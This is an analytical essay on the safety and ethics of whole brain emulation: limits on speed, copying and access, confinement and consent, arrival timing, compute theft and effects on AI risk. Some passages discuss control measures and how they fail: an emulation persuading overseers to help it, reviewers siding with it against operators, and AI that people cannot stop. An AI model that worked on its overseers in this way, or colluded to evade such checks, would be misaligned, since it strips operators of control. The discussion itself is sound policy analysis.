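Speed and copying have to be capped together, because an owner could get round a cap on speed by running more copies, or a cap on copies by running them faster. Developers could instead limit the total subjective time across all copies. If everyone has a 0.1 per cent chance of committing a grave act per subjective year, keeping the total risk below 1 per cent allows about ten subjective years. One copy running at five times natural speed would use this up in two calendar years, and ten copies at natural speed would use it up in one. Nobody knows the true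 yearly chance, so the limit would be based on a guess, but even a rough limit would force developers to decide which work was worth the risk.

Pauses give people time to catch up. An emulation that runs at five times natural speed for one day in five averages natural speed. It has no speed advantage over a person in the long run, but it can still respond quickly when it is on. The operators should schedule pauses by the copy's subjective time, not by the calendar.

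Restricted access may be the most useful limit for a first emulation, because it works even if the developers have misjudged the person. A copy that can't move money, operate machinery or change its own program can do only limited harm if it makes a bad decision. But it can still talk to its overseers, and might persuade one of them to help it. The restrictions would also hinder some jobs more than others. An emulated mathematician could work well with a library and no internet connection, while an emulated biologist would need people to carry out every experiment.

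Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss one bad plan in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one bad plan in a thousand. If they are copies of one person and always miss the same plans, they will miss one in ten, the same as a single reviewer. Emulated reviewers could keep up with a fast emulation, which no human could do. But on 2026 hardware, adding three would raise the cost from about $40,000 an hour to $160,000, and someone would have to make sure the reviewers didn't side with the emulation against their operators.

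All of these limits depend on the people who control the computer. An owner who wants faster results can lift a speed cap, so someone other than the owner would need the power to inspect the machines.

### Whether safety measures would wrong the copy

Confining, watching and pausing an innocent person would normally be a serious wrong. Bradley and Saad (2025) explore this in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* through an imaginary emulation named Emma. A company builds her from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She is incoherent at first, and the company adjusts her over millions of subjective years until she can think clearly. It then stages false escapes and chances to kill her enemies. Whenever she chooses badly, it erases her memory and adjusts her again. It also makes her averse to reflecting on her own values. Finally, it sells copies of her, including special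 editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

Bradley and Saad find ten likely wrongs in this story. The company creates Emma merely for use, destroys many of her copies and makes others suffer. It deceives, brainwashes and constantly watches her. It exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. There may be other wrongs that nobody has thought of, since a mind this strange might suffer in ways no human can imagine. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such minds and making them safe by these methods, and that developers should wait until they can answer every charge. They don't recommend creating dangerous minds and leaving them free, and they don't claim that decent treatment is impossible.

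Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has interests of her own at 50 per cent or more, but they would find even 1 per cent troubling. One stage of her training lasts about 10 million subjective years. If there is a 1 per cent chance that she matters as much as a human, the expected harm of mistreating her throughout that stage is like that of mistreating a person for 100,000 years.

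The company might claim self-defence, but many of the Emmas it destroys are too confused to threaten anyone, and it knowingly created whatever danger the others pose. The company might also give Emma enough pleasure to outweigh the harm. Bradley and Saad answer that stealing from a colleague wrongs her even if the thief once helped her get a pay rise, and that pleasure for one copy doesn't benefit another that the company has deleted. Finally, the company might say that a less scrupulous rival would treat emulations worse. That could be true, but if every company reasoned this way, their fear of one another would keep the race going.

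Unlike the emulations discussed so far, Emma isn't a copy of anyone in particular. A good copy of a carefully chosen person would start out sane, with an adult's values, and would not need millions of years of adjustment, so most of Emma's suffering and brainwashing would be unnecessary. If the copying went wrong, though, the developers could create a damaged person. Sandberg told Live Science that people would have a duty to care for brain-damaged emulations, and it is uncertain whether it would be acceptable to store one while researchers tried to build a better version.

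Even a perfect copy would face some of the same treatment, since restricted access is a form of confinement, reviews are surveillance, and staged temptations are deception. A cap at natural speed is milder. It takes away nothing that the original had, so it is hard to call it stunting, and it may even be in the copy's interest. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg has asked whether emulations would have a right to live in real time so that they could interact properly with everyone else. Long pauses would violate such a right, because a copy that was off for four days out of five would see its friends age five times as fast. *3. Uploading* suggests that all the copies of one person should share a single vote, which would give them some political voice without letting anyone win an election by copying himself.

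### Whether the original can consent for the copy

Emma could not have agreed to her treatment beforehand, because she did not exist. A human volunteer, however, could agree to every limit before the scan, and the copy would remember agreeing. If copying preserves the person, as some philosophers believe, the copy did agree. But Feygin and colleagues ask whether an emulation would be bound by a contract that "it had no part in signing". If the copy is a new person, the original had no more right to commit it to years of confinement than a mother has to sign away her adult daughter's freedom.

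Even if the copy is the same person, the original's agreement may not bind it for ever. The Declaration of Helsinki, the code of medical ethics that Feygin and colleagues want the project to follow, lets people withdraw from research at any time. The original could not know what life as an emulation would be like, and after a subjective century the copy might have little in common with the person who signed. If there were a thousand copies, some might be content while others wanted to stop.

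Bradley and Saad doubt that Emma could give informed consent, because the company has to deceive her so thoroughly. A volunteer could at least agree in advance to occasional staged tests, as people do in some psychology experiments. The copy would then know that any tempting offer might be a test, which would make the tests less revealing but might discourage it from misbehaving.

Nobody should be able to force the copy to work on the grounds that its original promised it would. But limits that protect other people may not need the copy's consent. When doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, a volunteer can leave the study but may still have to stay in isolation until she is no longer infectious. The developers of an emulation could be accused of creating the danger themselves, and the original's consent partly answers that charge because the original knowingly helped to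 create the danger. However, a vaccine volunteer's isolation ends within weeks, while an emulation's confinement might have no end date. A fair agreement would therefore need regular reviews by people who don't profit from the copy's work, and a way for the copy to earn more freedom.

Carboncopies is developing an ethics framework that covers informed consent and researchers' responsibilities over time. Bradley and Saad tentatively suggest legal protection for such minds, and a tax that rises both with the evidence that a system has interests and with how badly its owner treats it. The evidence would be strong for an emulation, so its owner could reduce the tax mainly by treating it better.

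A copy that no longer wanted to work should be able to choose between a quiet life under the same limits and a pause until conditions improved. Supporting the quiet life at natural speed would cost about $350 million a year on 2026 hardware, so developers would need to set the money aside before the scan. Otherwise the copy would in practice have to choose between working and being switched off.

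## How the order of discoveries affects the danger

Limits on a running copy will work better if people have time to learn from early mistakes, and that time depends partly on which piece of the technology comes last. An emulation needs a brain scan, enough neuroscience to interpret it and enough computing power. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats scanning and modelling as largely separate problems, which researchers might solve decades apart.

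If computing power comes last, researchers will already be emulating small animals while the human brain is still too expensive, so everyone will be able to see human emulation coming. The first human emulation will use most of the computing power its makers can afford. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough may be sudden. Sandberg (2014) warns in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* that it could happen when most people think the field has made no progress for years and isn't worth watching. If scanning comes last, the first few people scanned may become the templates for a large number of emulations.

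### Why earlier may be safer

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If it comes later, there might be a hardware overhang, meaning that the hardware needed to run it is already cheap. According to AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, the alternative is that the software is ready while the hardware is still very expensive, which keeps the first systems rare.

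Suppose the cost of running an emulation falls tenfold every decade, and a project can afford only one copy in 2040. If the scan and the model are ready by then, the project can run ten copies in 2050 and a hundred in 2060, so everyone else has twenty years to get used to them. If the last piece of neuroscience doesn't arrive until 2060, the project starts with a hundred copies.

Sandberg and Shulman had made a similar argument about artificial intelligence in a 2010 talk, which Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). They thought missing ideas can hold up a field for a long time because hiring more people doesn't help much. For example, 10,000 researchers probably can't do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten. Chips keep improving in the meantime, so they found it hard to see how a late transition could be smooth. A sudden transition would leave little time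 for safety work, and the advantage of being first would tempt developers to skip some of it.

Shulman had also argued, in a 2008 debate with Hanson, that a large stock of chips would make emulations improve faster, because emulated engineers could work on the emulation software. If they find a way to run 10 per cent more copies on the same chips, a project with ten emulations gains one engineer, while a project with 4,000 gains 400, who can all look for the next improvement. Shulman thought a government could get the chips by nationalising data centres, and that a private project could bargain in secret with a few dozen billionaires and chief executives, or blackmail them.

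Hanson doubted that one project could get so far ahead. He expected fierce competition and many leaks, and he pointed out that the first team to build an emulation might not be the first to build a cheap one. Shulman replied that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for at least a few months.

Whether a few months is enough depends on how fast the emulations run. At 1,000 times natural speed, they would experience 250 subjective years during a three-month lead. The leaks Hanson describes would therefore do much more to keep rivals level if emulation arrived early, on slow and expensive hardware, than if it arrived late.

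### Sandberg's arrival model

Sandberg's 2014 model estimates when emulation might arrive and which prerequisite would come last. It is a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result and repeats the process, in this case for 100,000 scenarios.

| Quantity | How the model sets it |
|---|---|
| Detail needed | Random, centred on the currents and voltages within neurons, with a spread of about one level |
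| Budget for computing | Between $1 million and $1 billion, with low budgets as likely as high ones on a logarithmic scale |
| Computing power per dollar | An S-shaped curve fitted to random samples of past data, so that progress eventually levels off |
| Start of serious scanning research | Any time within 30 years |
| Time from then to a working scanner | About 10 years on average, with a standard deviation of 10 |
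| Time from then to a working model | Much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

Emulation arrives in each scenario when the slowest of the three is ready:

*T* = max(*T*hardware, *T*scanning, *T*neuroscience)

Sandberg also ran the model with an older set of computing data, and again with exponential growth instead of the S-shaped curve. The dates in the table cover only scenarios in which emulation arrives.

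| | Main version | Older data | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Hardware never good enough | 20% | 51% | Does not arise |
| Computing power last | 56% | 32% | Usually |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | Seldom |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | Seldom |

In the main version, only 2.4 per cent of arrivals come before 2040.

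In *Computing cost floor soon*, Hanson criticised an earlier version of the model for assuming that the cost of computing will soon stop falling for good. In many of Sandberg's scenarios, it would then always be cheaper to grow a mind in a womb than to run one on a machine, which Hanson found wildly implausible. He also objected to the assumption that the money available for a project never grows. Assuming exponential growth in computing instead removes the floor but postpones the median arrival by 51 years, because the fitted exponential follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. The choice of curve therefore affects the estimate more than the choice of data does.

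The neuroscience dates are the weakest part of the model. Sandberg admits that nobody can tell how long an open-ended problem like this will take until they know what kind of problem it is, and he calls the inputs his own guesses. The model is still useful for showing how the order of arrival affects the size of the overhang.

Sandberg measures this with "overshoot", the number of emulations that $1 million will run on the day emulation first works. He thinks emulations start to compete with human workers at about one emulation per $1 million. When computing power comes last, overshoot lies between 0.001 and 1 by definition, because no budget in the model is above $1 billion. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, overshoot is most often below 1,000, but in the highest quarter of results it is at least several billion. Those extreme cases occur when the breakthrough comes late and the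 brain turns out to be surprisingly simple to emulate. Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take them.

### How many emulations today's chips could run

Sufficient computing power was the last requirement to be met in more than half of Sandberg's main scenarios, but it may already exist. In theory, the El Capitan supercomputer could hold one emulation that can learn, and renting enough chips for a year would cost about $350 million, well within the budgets he considered. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) also says that neither hardware nor algorithms are the main barrier to better brain models.

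If the reference model behind those costs has enough detail, scanning or neuroscience will come last. Among Sandberg's main scenarios in which computing power was not last, neuroscience came last about four times as often as scanning. But scanning a human brain is also a long way off. Asimov Press reports that PATHFINDER, Google's program for tracing neurons, can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so a million copies working in parallel would need about two years to proofread one.

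AI 2027 forecasts about 40 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2026. If each emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 of them to run at natural speed, that could run 1,000 to 4,000 emulations. The number depends enormously on how much detail a faithful copy needs.

| What is enough for a faithful copy | H100-equivalents per copy | Copies on 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| A small network distilled from an emulation (10¹⁵ FLOPS) | About 15 | 2.7 million |
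| The reference model, most weak synapses deleted | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| The reference model, no synapses deleted | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| Full electrophysiology (10²² FLOPS) | Nearly 80 million | One, at half natural speed |

Nobody has shown that the distilled network in the first row would stay faithful to a person for more than a few seconds. For the reference model, there is already an overhang in that the world has far more chips than one emulation needs. But running emulations on all of them would take every AI chip on Earth away from its present work and produce a workforce smaller than that of many large companies.

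There is no overhang yet by Sandberg's measure. One emulation would need a computer in El Capitan's class, which costs about $600 million, so $1 million buys 1/600 of an emulation. This fraction is near the bottom of the range he gives for cases where computing power comes last. If the reference model began working tomorrow, its first emulations would be rare and expensive, much as Eckersley and Sandberg would hope.

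Electricity would also limit the number of emulations. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 20,000 needed for one emulation would draw up to 14 megawatts. A human brain uses about 20 watts. A million emulations would need up to 14 terawatts, roughly four times the world's average electricity production. Carboncopies responds to the fear that a bad person might make millions of copies of himself partly by pointing out how much they would cost to run. This is a very good argument on 2026 hardware, since a million copies would cost about $40 billion an hour.

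This answer would no longer hold if the software became much more efficient. In the 2008 debate, Hanson expected the first emulations to simulate far more detail than they needed, and engineers to improve efficiency by several orders of magnitude quite easily before further gains became hard. A thousandfold gain would let the same chips run 1 to 4 million emulations instead of 1,000 to 4,000. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could achieve such gains without understanding how the brain works, and thought that anyone who could achieve them would also be able to upgrade the emulations. The estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 chips already includes some of the easier gains, so a further thousandfold gain looks less likely than it did in 2008.

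### Whether delay still makes the overhang larger

Delay probably still makes the overhang larger. If computing power is already sufficient, every year spent waiting for a scan or a model adds chips that the first emulations could use. Suppose the cost of an emulation starts at $600 million and falls tenfold each decade. An emulation that arrived in 2036 would cost $60 million. The cost would reach $1 million after about 28 years, and by 2064, Sandberg's median date, $1 million would buy about ten emulations.

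Even if chips improve faster, the overhang may not grow at the same rate. If arithmetic keeps improving faster than memory, the world will be able to run fewer emulations than its total of H100-equivalents suggests. The overhang could also stop growing if memory stopped getting cheaper or electricity ran short.

The answer would change completely if a faithful copy needed the full electrophysiology in the last row of the table, because computing power might then come last. A delay in neuroscience would do little harm for some decades, since nobody could afford to run a human emulation anyway. It would also give researchers more time to test their methods on mice.

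The danger also depends on what people delay. According to Scientific American, there is a case for holding back neuroscience and brain imaging until it is clearer whether uploading is a good idea, though both have many other uses, from medicine to finding landmines. If that research stopped while chip production carried on, the overhang would grow. Slowing chip production as well would avoid this, but *Why early singularities are softer*, which mentions deliberately slowing Moore's law, questions who would want to. Sandberg suggested instead working harder on scanning and on the neuroscience that emulation needs, so that emulation would arrive while hardware was still the limit. He added that researchers might get stuck on the neuroscience, which would produce the same overhang. If the reference model is roughly right, that overhang has already begun to form.

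If whole brain emulation arrives early, while computing power is still limited, it is safer only in that its effects would be less sudden. Hurried researchers might get the update rules wrong and produce an emulation whose character slowly changed. But nobody could use 2026 hardware to put a faulty emulation in charge of thousands of factories. If only a few copies could run, and only at about the speed of a biological brain, their operators would have a better chance of noticing the fault before it spread.

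### Scanning before understanding

Eckersley and Sandberg also think it may be safer if people scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. Suppose laboratories have scanned 1,000 people by the time somebody finds the right update rules. The world's chips could be running all of them within months. If the update rules come first, the chips will already be available when the first scan is finished, and the quickest way to use them will be to run 1,000 copies of that one person. A mistake in choosing one person would matter much less if there were 999 others.

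The paper calls this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario, and there are possible reasons to doubt it. Scanning first means that neuroscience comes last, and this order is the most likely to bring a sudden breakthrough, which conflicts with the paper's own advice to keep the change gradual. One company might also own all the stored scans, and it could copy its favourite and ignore the other 999. And the people scanned early would probably be those who had arranged to have their brains preserved, whom nobody had screened for how they treat others.

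Early scans could also turn out to be useless if laboratories recorded only the shapes of neurons and neuroscientists later found that they needed the receptors too. Preserving whole brains without slicing them would avoid this, since technicians could scan the tissue later with better methods. But an unscanned brain doesn't add anyone to the starting population, so this safeguard works only if technicians can then scan the brains quickly.

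### Stolen chips and stolen people

All these estimates of how quickly emulations could multiply assume that their owners pay for the chips. Eckersley and Sandberg think the danger depends heavily on whether they could steal computing power instead. Emulation looks comparatively safe if computer owners can protect their machines from thieves, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing power is easy to steal. A government with a single emulation could then run many copies of it on its rivals' machines, and the rivals might attack first to prevent this.

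Stealing the computing power to run emulations would be hard with the reference model. A thief who took over 1 per cent of the world's 40 million H100-equivalents could run 10 to 40 emulations, but the owners of those 400,000 chips would soon notice. Hijacked home computers would be little use because messages between them take tens of milliseconds, while an emulation at natural speed has a tenth of a millisecond for each step. The emulation would run hundreds of times too slowly. The thief would need whole data centres whose chips were already linked.

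Stealing an emulated person would also take time, because copying a snapshot of 1 to 3.5 petabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link would take between nine days and a month. A guard watching the outgoing traffic might notice the copying, though someone on the staff could carry out the drives. *The Age of Em* predicts that most emulations will fear the theft of their minds, which could lead to torture, slavery or the exposure of their secrets.

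Theft would become much easier if emulations became smaller. If each emulation needed only 15 chips, a thief who controlled a single hall of 20,000 chips could run more than 1,300 emulations. An overhang therefore lets honest owners run more emulations, but it also lets thieves do more damage.

It is hard to say whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage by then. A contributor to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science-fiction forum, suggests that a highly competent artificial intelligence would find it relatively easy to hack or enslave an emulation. Recent software has helped both sides. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, automated systems found 54 planted security flaws and repaired 43 of them. That November, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude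 model to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Defenders can now find flaws more easily, but they still have to install every repair, because an attacker can get in through a single unrepaired machine.

### Why the advice on openness could reverse

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open science and open-source software, because they find some reasons to think computers can be made secure. If methods were published, many groups could start at about the same time, so none would get the long head start that Shulman feared. Outsiders could also look for mistakes that a secretive company might prefer not to find in the update rules. Anyone who wanted to run many emulations would still have to pay for the chips.

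If computers can't be secured, the same publications would give a working program to anyone able to steal the computing power to run it. A small criminal group that could never have developed emulation could then run it on other people's machines. If the program were kept secret, thieves would have to steal it too, but with computers that insecure, it probably wouldn't stay secret for long.

Publishing emulation methods is easier to accept than publishing people's brain scans. A laboratory can publish its update rules and the program that runs them without releasing anybody's scan, and it can let outside experts inspect a scan without giving them a copy. Researchers could publish work on worms, flies and mice now and decide about the human version later, when they know how many chips it needs and how well data centres resist attack. But work on mice may reveal most of what someone needs to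 emulate a person, and nobody can take back a published method. Researchers may therefore have to decide about openness well before the first human emulation.

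## Whether emulation research should be slowed because of artificial intelligence

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that can do nearly any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Many researchers worry that it could pursue goals its makers never intended, and that people would be unable to stop it. Whether to speed up or delay emulation research therefore depends partly on how emulation would change the danger from AI. An emulation might be a safer kind of powerful mind, but the research needed to build one might help people build dangerous AI first.

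### The case for emulation first

An AI's goals come from its training, and its developers can't be sure what it has learned to want. A faithful emulation would start with a person's motives, so someone who asked it to shorten a hospital's waiting list wouldn't have to tell it not to kill the patients. Supporters hope that emulations could work out how to make AI safe, or help to enforce a halt in its development. Salamon and Shulman suggested early on that emulation might help people build safe AI.

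Supporters also think progress towards emulation would be easier to check than progress towards a newly invented mind, which has no original to compare it with. A laboratory can, for example, compare an emulated mouse with a real one.

An emulation with human motives would not necessarily be safe. The copying could distort those motives, power could make the emulation more selfish, and if it made itself much more intelligent, it would have an enormous advantage over everyone else. But if AI is likely enough to end in disaster, emulating a flawed human mind could still be less risky.

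### Bostrom's two objections

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, examined this case in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He saw possible advantages in reaching emulation before AI, including the emulations' human motives and a slower transition, but he gave two reasons why promoting emulation might backfire.

One risk of emulation research is that it might instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying any person. Such AI could run on ordinary chips as well as neuromorphic ones. Its developers might assemble it from pieces of brain circuitry they only half understood, and it would not necessarily have human motives. Bostrom thought it might be more dangerous than either an emulation or an AI designed from scratch.

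His other objection is that emulation may not replace the dangerous transition to AI. People, or emulations, would probably go on to build advanced AI anyway, so the world would have to survive two transitions. If AI came first and went well, it could help to manage the arrival of emulation. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if AI comes first, *e* the chance during a transition to emulation, and *b* the chance when AI follows emulation. Emulation first is safer only if

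*e* + (1 − *e*) × *b* < *a*

Suppose *a* is 20 per cent and *e* is 10 per cent. To reduce the total risk, emulations would have to nearly halve the danger from AI, bringing *b* below about 11 per cent. They might manage it, since emulated researchers could spend many subjective years on the problem. But suppose that pushing for emulation also has an even chance of producing neuromorphic AI first, and that this carries a 30 per cent risk. Then, even if emulations could cut *b* to 5 per cent, the total risk would be about 22 per cent, which is higher than the 20 per cent risk without emulation.

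These numbers are only illustrative, but they show which beliefs matter. Bostrom concluded that promoting emulation makes the most sense for someone who is very pessimistic about humans' ability to make AI safe unaided, is not too worried about neuromorphic AI or a second transition, and expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time.

### Partial emulations

More recent critics have expanded the worry about neuromorphic AI into a general argument against emulation research. They object mainly to what researchers would have to discover before they could build an emulation. They think a true human emulation would itself be very useful and probably worth its risks, given how dangerous they expect AI to be.

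A partial emulation is a working model of some part or aspect of a brain, or the knowledge needed to build one. Examples include a model that predicts a single neuron's behaviour over several weeks and a description of how a patch of cortex learns. The critics argue that researchers will master some parts of the brain long before others, so useful partial emulations will exist well before a whole one. They expect AI developers to use these to build more capable AI sooner, which would leave less time to make it safe. On this view, solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems does harm, and only nearly complete success does good. The critics think emulation research is harmful by default because a project is much more likely to stall in the middle than to finish.

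The history of the field supports the claim that partial results come first. Researchers have had the worm's wiring for forty years and still can't reproduce its learning, and the fly model can predict feeding movements but has no memory. Nobody has a plausible way to go directly from no emulation to a human one.

The critics also have a good answer to people who say that AI companies are advancing quickly anyway and don't need help from neuroscience. The plan to use emulations against dangerous AI assumes that a human mind can still do something important that AI can't. If so, emulation researchers must reproduce that ability in a computer, and they may do it before they can reproduce the rest of the person. If AI can already do everything that matters, an emulation adds much less.

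A partial emulation isn't dangerous merely because it comes before a full one. A program that predicts when a fly will extend its proboscis is of little use to an AI company. The most valuable part would probably be the update rules, which also look like the hardest to discover. If researchers found these rules last, most of the earlier work would give AI developers very little, and the harmful period might be short. It would be long if researchers found the rules early and then needed twenty years to scan a human brain.

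Starting with animals does not settle the matter. A supporter might say that an emulated mouse would never take over the world, however long it ran. Critics reply that somebody else could enlarge the mouse's simulated cortex many times and train it as an AI. Nobody has tried this, so nobody knows whether enlarging the cortex would make it more intelligent. Jin and colleagues have done something distantly similar by training an artificial network with a fly's wiring to control a simulated body.

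Whether the research is harmful overall depends on how often projects finish. Suppose partial results raise the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, and a completed emulation would lower it by ten points. The expected benefit would then offset the harm if one project in ten succeeded. If partial results raised the chance by only a tenth of a point, one success in a hundred would be enough. The critics give good reasons to think success is unlikely, but they don't measure how much harm partial results would do.

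Partial results could also do some good. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that the neuroscience behind emulation might lead to fast brain-computer interfaces long before it leads to a whole emulation, and that these might help people control AI. Medicine could benefit too. A curve that shows only harm until the last few per cent is therefore too simple.

### Whether AI developers would use them

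The critics cite Flourish, a start-up with $500 million in funding, as evidence that AI developers are ready to exploit discoveries about the brain. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), which relays a report in Wired, gives the same amount and a valuation of $2.5 billion. Flourish plans a neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes, where it will study, among other things, cortical columns, small groups of neurons that may be a basic unit of the brain's information processing. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years.

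Flourish's stated aim is less alarming than the critics' account suggests. The company mainly wants AI that uses less electricity, since it calculates that a server-grade graphics chip needs about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information. However, it also plans to release a model that can learn continuously, and an emulation's update rules would have to reproduce how the brain does this. The company is therefore good evidence that investors will pay for such discoveries, but not that anyone has made them.

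Flourish also weakens the case against emulation projects in one respect. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that work aimed specifically at emulation receives low tens of millions of dollars a year, so this one investment is probably larger than more than a decade of that funding. If a well-funded company is already looking for the brain's learning methods, a small emulation project may only speed up a discovery that would have been made anyway.

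AI has borrowed little from neuroscience in recent years, and even famous examples of borrowing can be misleading. Richard Sutton developed temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from errors in its own predictions, nearly a decade before Wolfram Schultz and colleagues reported in 1997 that dopamine neurons seem to signal errors of this kind.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* uses this history to estimate that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about 0.8 days, with a range from 0.2 to 4 days. It credits neuroscience with about 3 per cent of current progress in AI, and assumes that $100 million would be about 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives about 0.2 per cent of a year.

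The critics reply that brains have contributed little because neuroscience has not got very far. If they are right, the past is a poor guide to what would happen when a project came close to emulating a person. The estimate of 0.8 days is also an average, so it is consistent with a rare disaster, such as a 1 in 2,300 chance of bringing AGI forward by five years. Finally, the estimate treats emulation research as typical neuroscience, although emulation needs the knowledge that would be most useful for building a mind.

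### Secret projects and copying without understanding

An emulation project might avoid helping AI developers if it kept everything secret until it had a complete emulation, but that would be hard to do. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning one human brain within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and, at the busiest time, 1,500 to 4,000 workers. Suppliers would notice the orders, and some staff would take what they had learned to AI companies. The Manhattan Project, with well over 100,000 workers, kept the atomic bomb from the public for about three years but did not keep the design from Soviet spies. An emulation project might have to stay secret for decades. Even a rumour that it had succeeded would show competitors that the method was worth pursuing.

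Another idea is to copy the brain without understanding it, by recording every atom with a perfect scanner and simulating them all on an enormous computer. No such machines exist, and every realistic plan requires researchers to work out which details matter so that they can save computation. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, compares the problem to running the 1972 video game *Pong*. He says that even the fastest modern computers couldn't run it in real time by simulating its individual transistors. But a programmer who understands the game's logic can make it run on almost anything.

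Copying alone would not prevent theft either. Anyone who could copy a whole brain could also copy a piece of cortex, and probably could have done so years earlier.

A project could instead build only frozen emulations, without researching the update rules. This would avoid producing the most dangerous knowledge but give up most of the benefit, because a frozen emulation could not spend subjective years learning how to make AI safe. The critics think a person who lasted for one minute would be about as useful as existing language models.

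Some supporters are more hopeful about such short-lived copies, and imagine large numbers of them, each thinking for perhaps thirty seconds and passing the result on. This resembles Shulman's workforce of temporary copies, but with much shorter lives. Nobody has shown that such a group could solve a problem that needs months of learning. If developers used machine learning to make the copies last longer, the copies might lose the human character that was the reason for copying a person.

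### Mapping the parts of the brain behind innate drives

Byrnes agrees that a project to build a true human emulation would probably do harm, but he disagrees about connectomics, the mapping of the brain's connections. He argued for it in a 2023 post, *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*. His argument depends on dividing the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers.

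On his account, the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout, and AI developers would most like to copy this method. The steering part, mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate drives that determine what a person finds rewarding or painful, including company and the approval of others. Something in these drives helps make people capable of kindness, and AI designers might be able to build a similar drive into a system that learns from rewards.

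He expects a complete map to help much more with the steering part than with the cortex. Biologists have already published thousands of studies of the cortex and a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. A map might also reveal much more about what an animal has learned than about how it learns something new. The steering part is harder to study piece by piece, because it consists of a few thousand groups of neurons that each do something different. Researchers carefully characterise only about ten groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map could help researchers choose which groups to study first.

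Byrnes also thinks researchers won't gain this knowledge unless they set out to find it. A company can build a very capable AI without knowing how to give it compassion, so it has little commercial reason to find out. By contrast, many of the discoveries that researchers describe as safety work are ones AI developers would need anyway.

The critics reply that a map of the whole brain includes the cortex. Publishing it would make a mouse emulation easier, and the human cortex might hold surprises that the mouse's does not. They also distrust accepting a small acceleration of AI in the hope of a large gain in safety. People working on AI safety have often made this trade, and the critics think the gain rarely came. Funders were no better at telling good trades from bad ones. The critics also suspect that research safe enough to publish is too far from the central questions to answer them. It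 might explain a drive in a normal brain but not what happens to that drive when a mind rewrites itself.

Byrnes answers that earlier mistakes are a reason to examine each proposal closely, but not to reject them all. He would accept only a small speedup in AI development, and he thinks this project would cause a very small one. He also expects that people will eventually have to make AI safe, so even a long delay would not make the knowledge useless.

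Byrnes's argument that the cost would be modest is more convincing than his argument for the benefit. The benefit is less certain, partly because the hypothalamus depends heavily on neuropeptides, which electron microscopes mostly can't identify. Expansion microscopy would help, but Byrnes himself says that a map alone won't show which neurons produce compassion. A project could partly answer the critics' objection by mapping only the hypothalamus and brainstem, though anyone could then use the same improved methods on the cortex.

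Byrnes thinks a basic map of the human brain might take until 2040, or until 2050 or later with less money. He puts the chance that AGI is more than twenty years away at somewhat below 50 per cent, so on his own figures the map might well come too late, after AGI.

### Too late and too expensive to matter

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that emulation will probably do little to reduce the danger from AI. The author wrote it in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic. The author claims the ideas as their own and edited the main text closely, but Claude wrote most of the appendices, including the 0.8-day estimate. That estimate therefore deserves careful checking, despite its apparent precision.

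The author expects AGI to arrive before whole brain emulation and to be far cheaper. Writing a 2,000-word memo costs a few cents with a leading language model, while an emulation would need several hours at about $40,000 an hour, roughly a million times as much. The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Distilling the emulation into a smaller network might reduce its cost, but the author doubts that this would make it competitive, because the brain did not evolve to run efficiently on computer chips.

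An emulation would therefore be worth having only for something that required a human mind. Developers could copy trusted people, but unless the copies were extremely accurate, they might behave as if drunk or insane. Developers could also try to turn an emulation gradually into a superintelligence with human values. The author thinks this would be harder than making an AI safe, since much smaller changes to a brain's chemistry already alter personality. Researchers could also study an emulation as a working example of human values, but they can already question living people, and language models have learned a good deal about human values from what people write.

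These are strong objections to developing emulations for their labour, but weaker objections to developing them as minds we could trust. Language models may describe human values very well without being governed by them, and this is what worries people who favour emulation.

To estimate whether a $100 million investment in emulation would be worthwhile, the author considers a future in which countries agree to stop developing AI and emulations arrive before the agreement breaks down. The calculation uses five estimates.

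| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Time by which the money brings emulation forward | 0.3 months |
| Chance that this makes the difference, if there is an agreement | 0.3% |
| Chance that emulations are useful in principle | 10% |
| Chance of such an agreement, if they are | 10% |
| Fall in the chance of an existential catastrophe if emulations arrive in time | 10 percentage points |

The first row is used to calculate the second, so the result is the product of the last four rows, or about 3 in a million.

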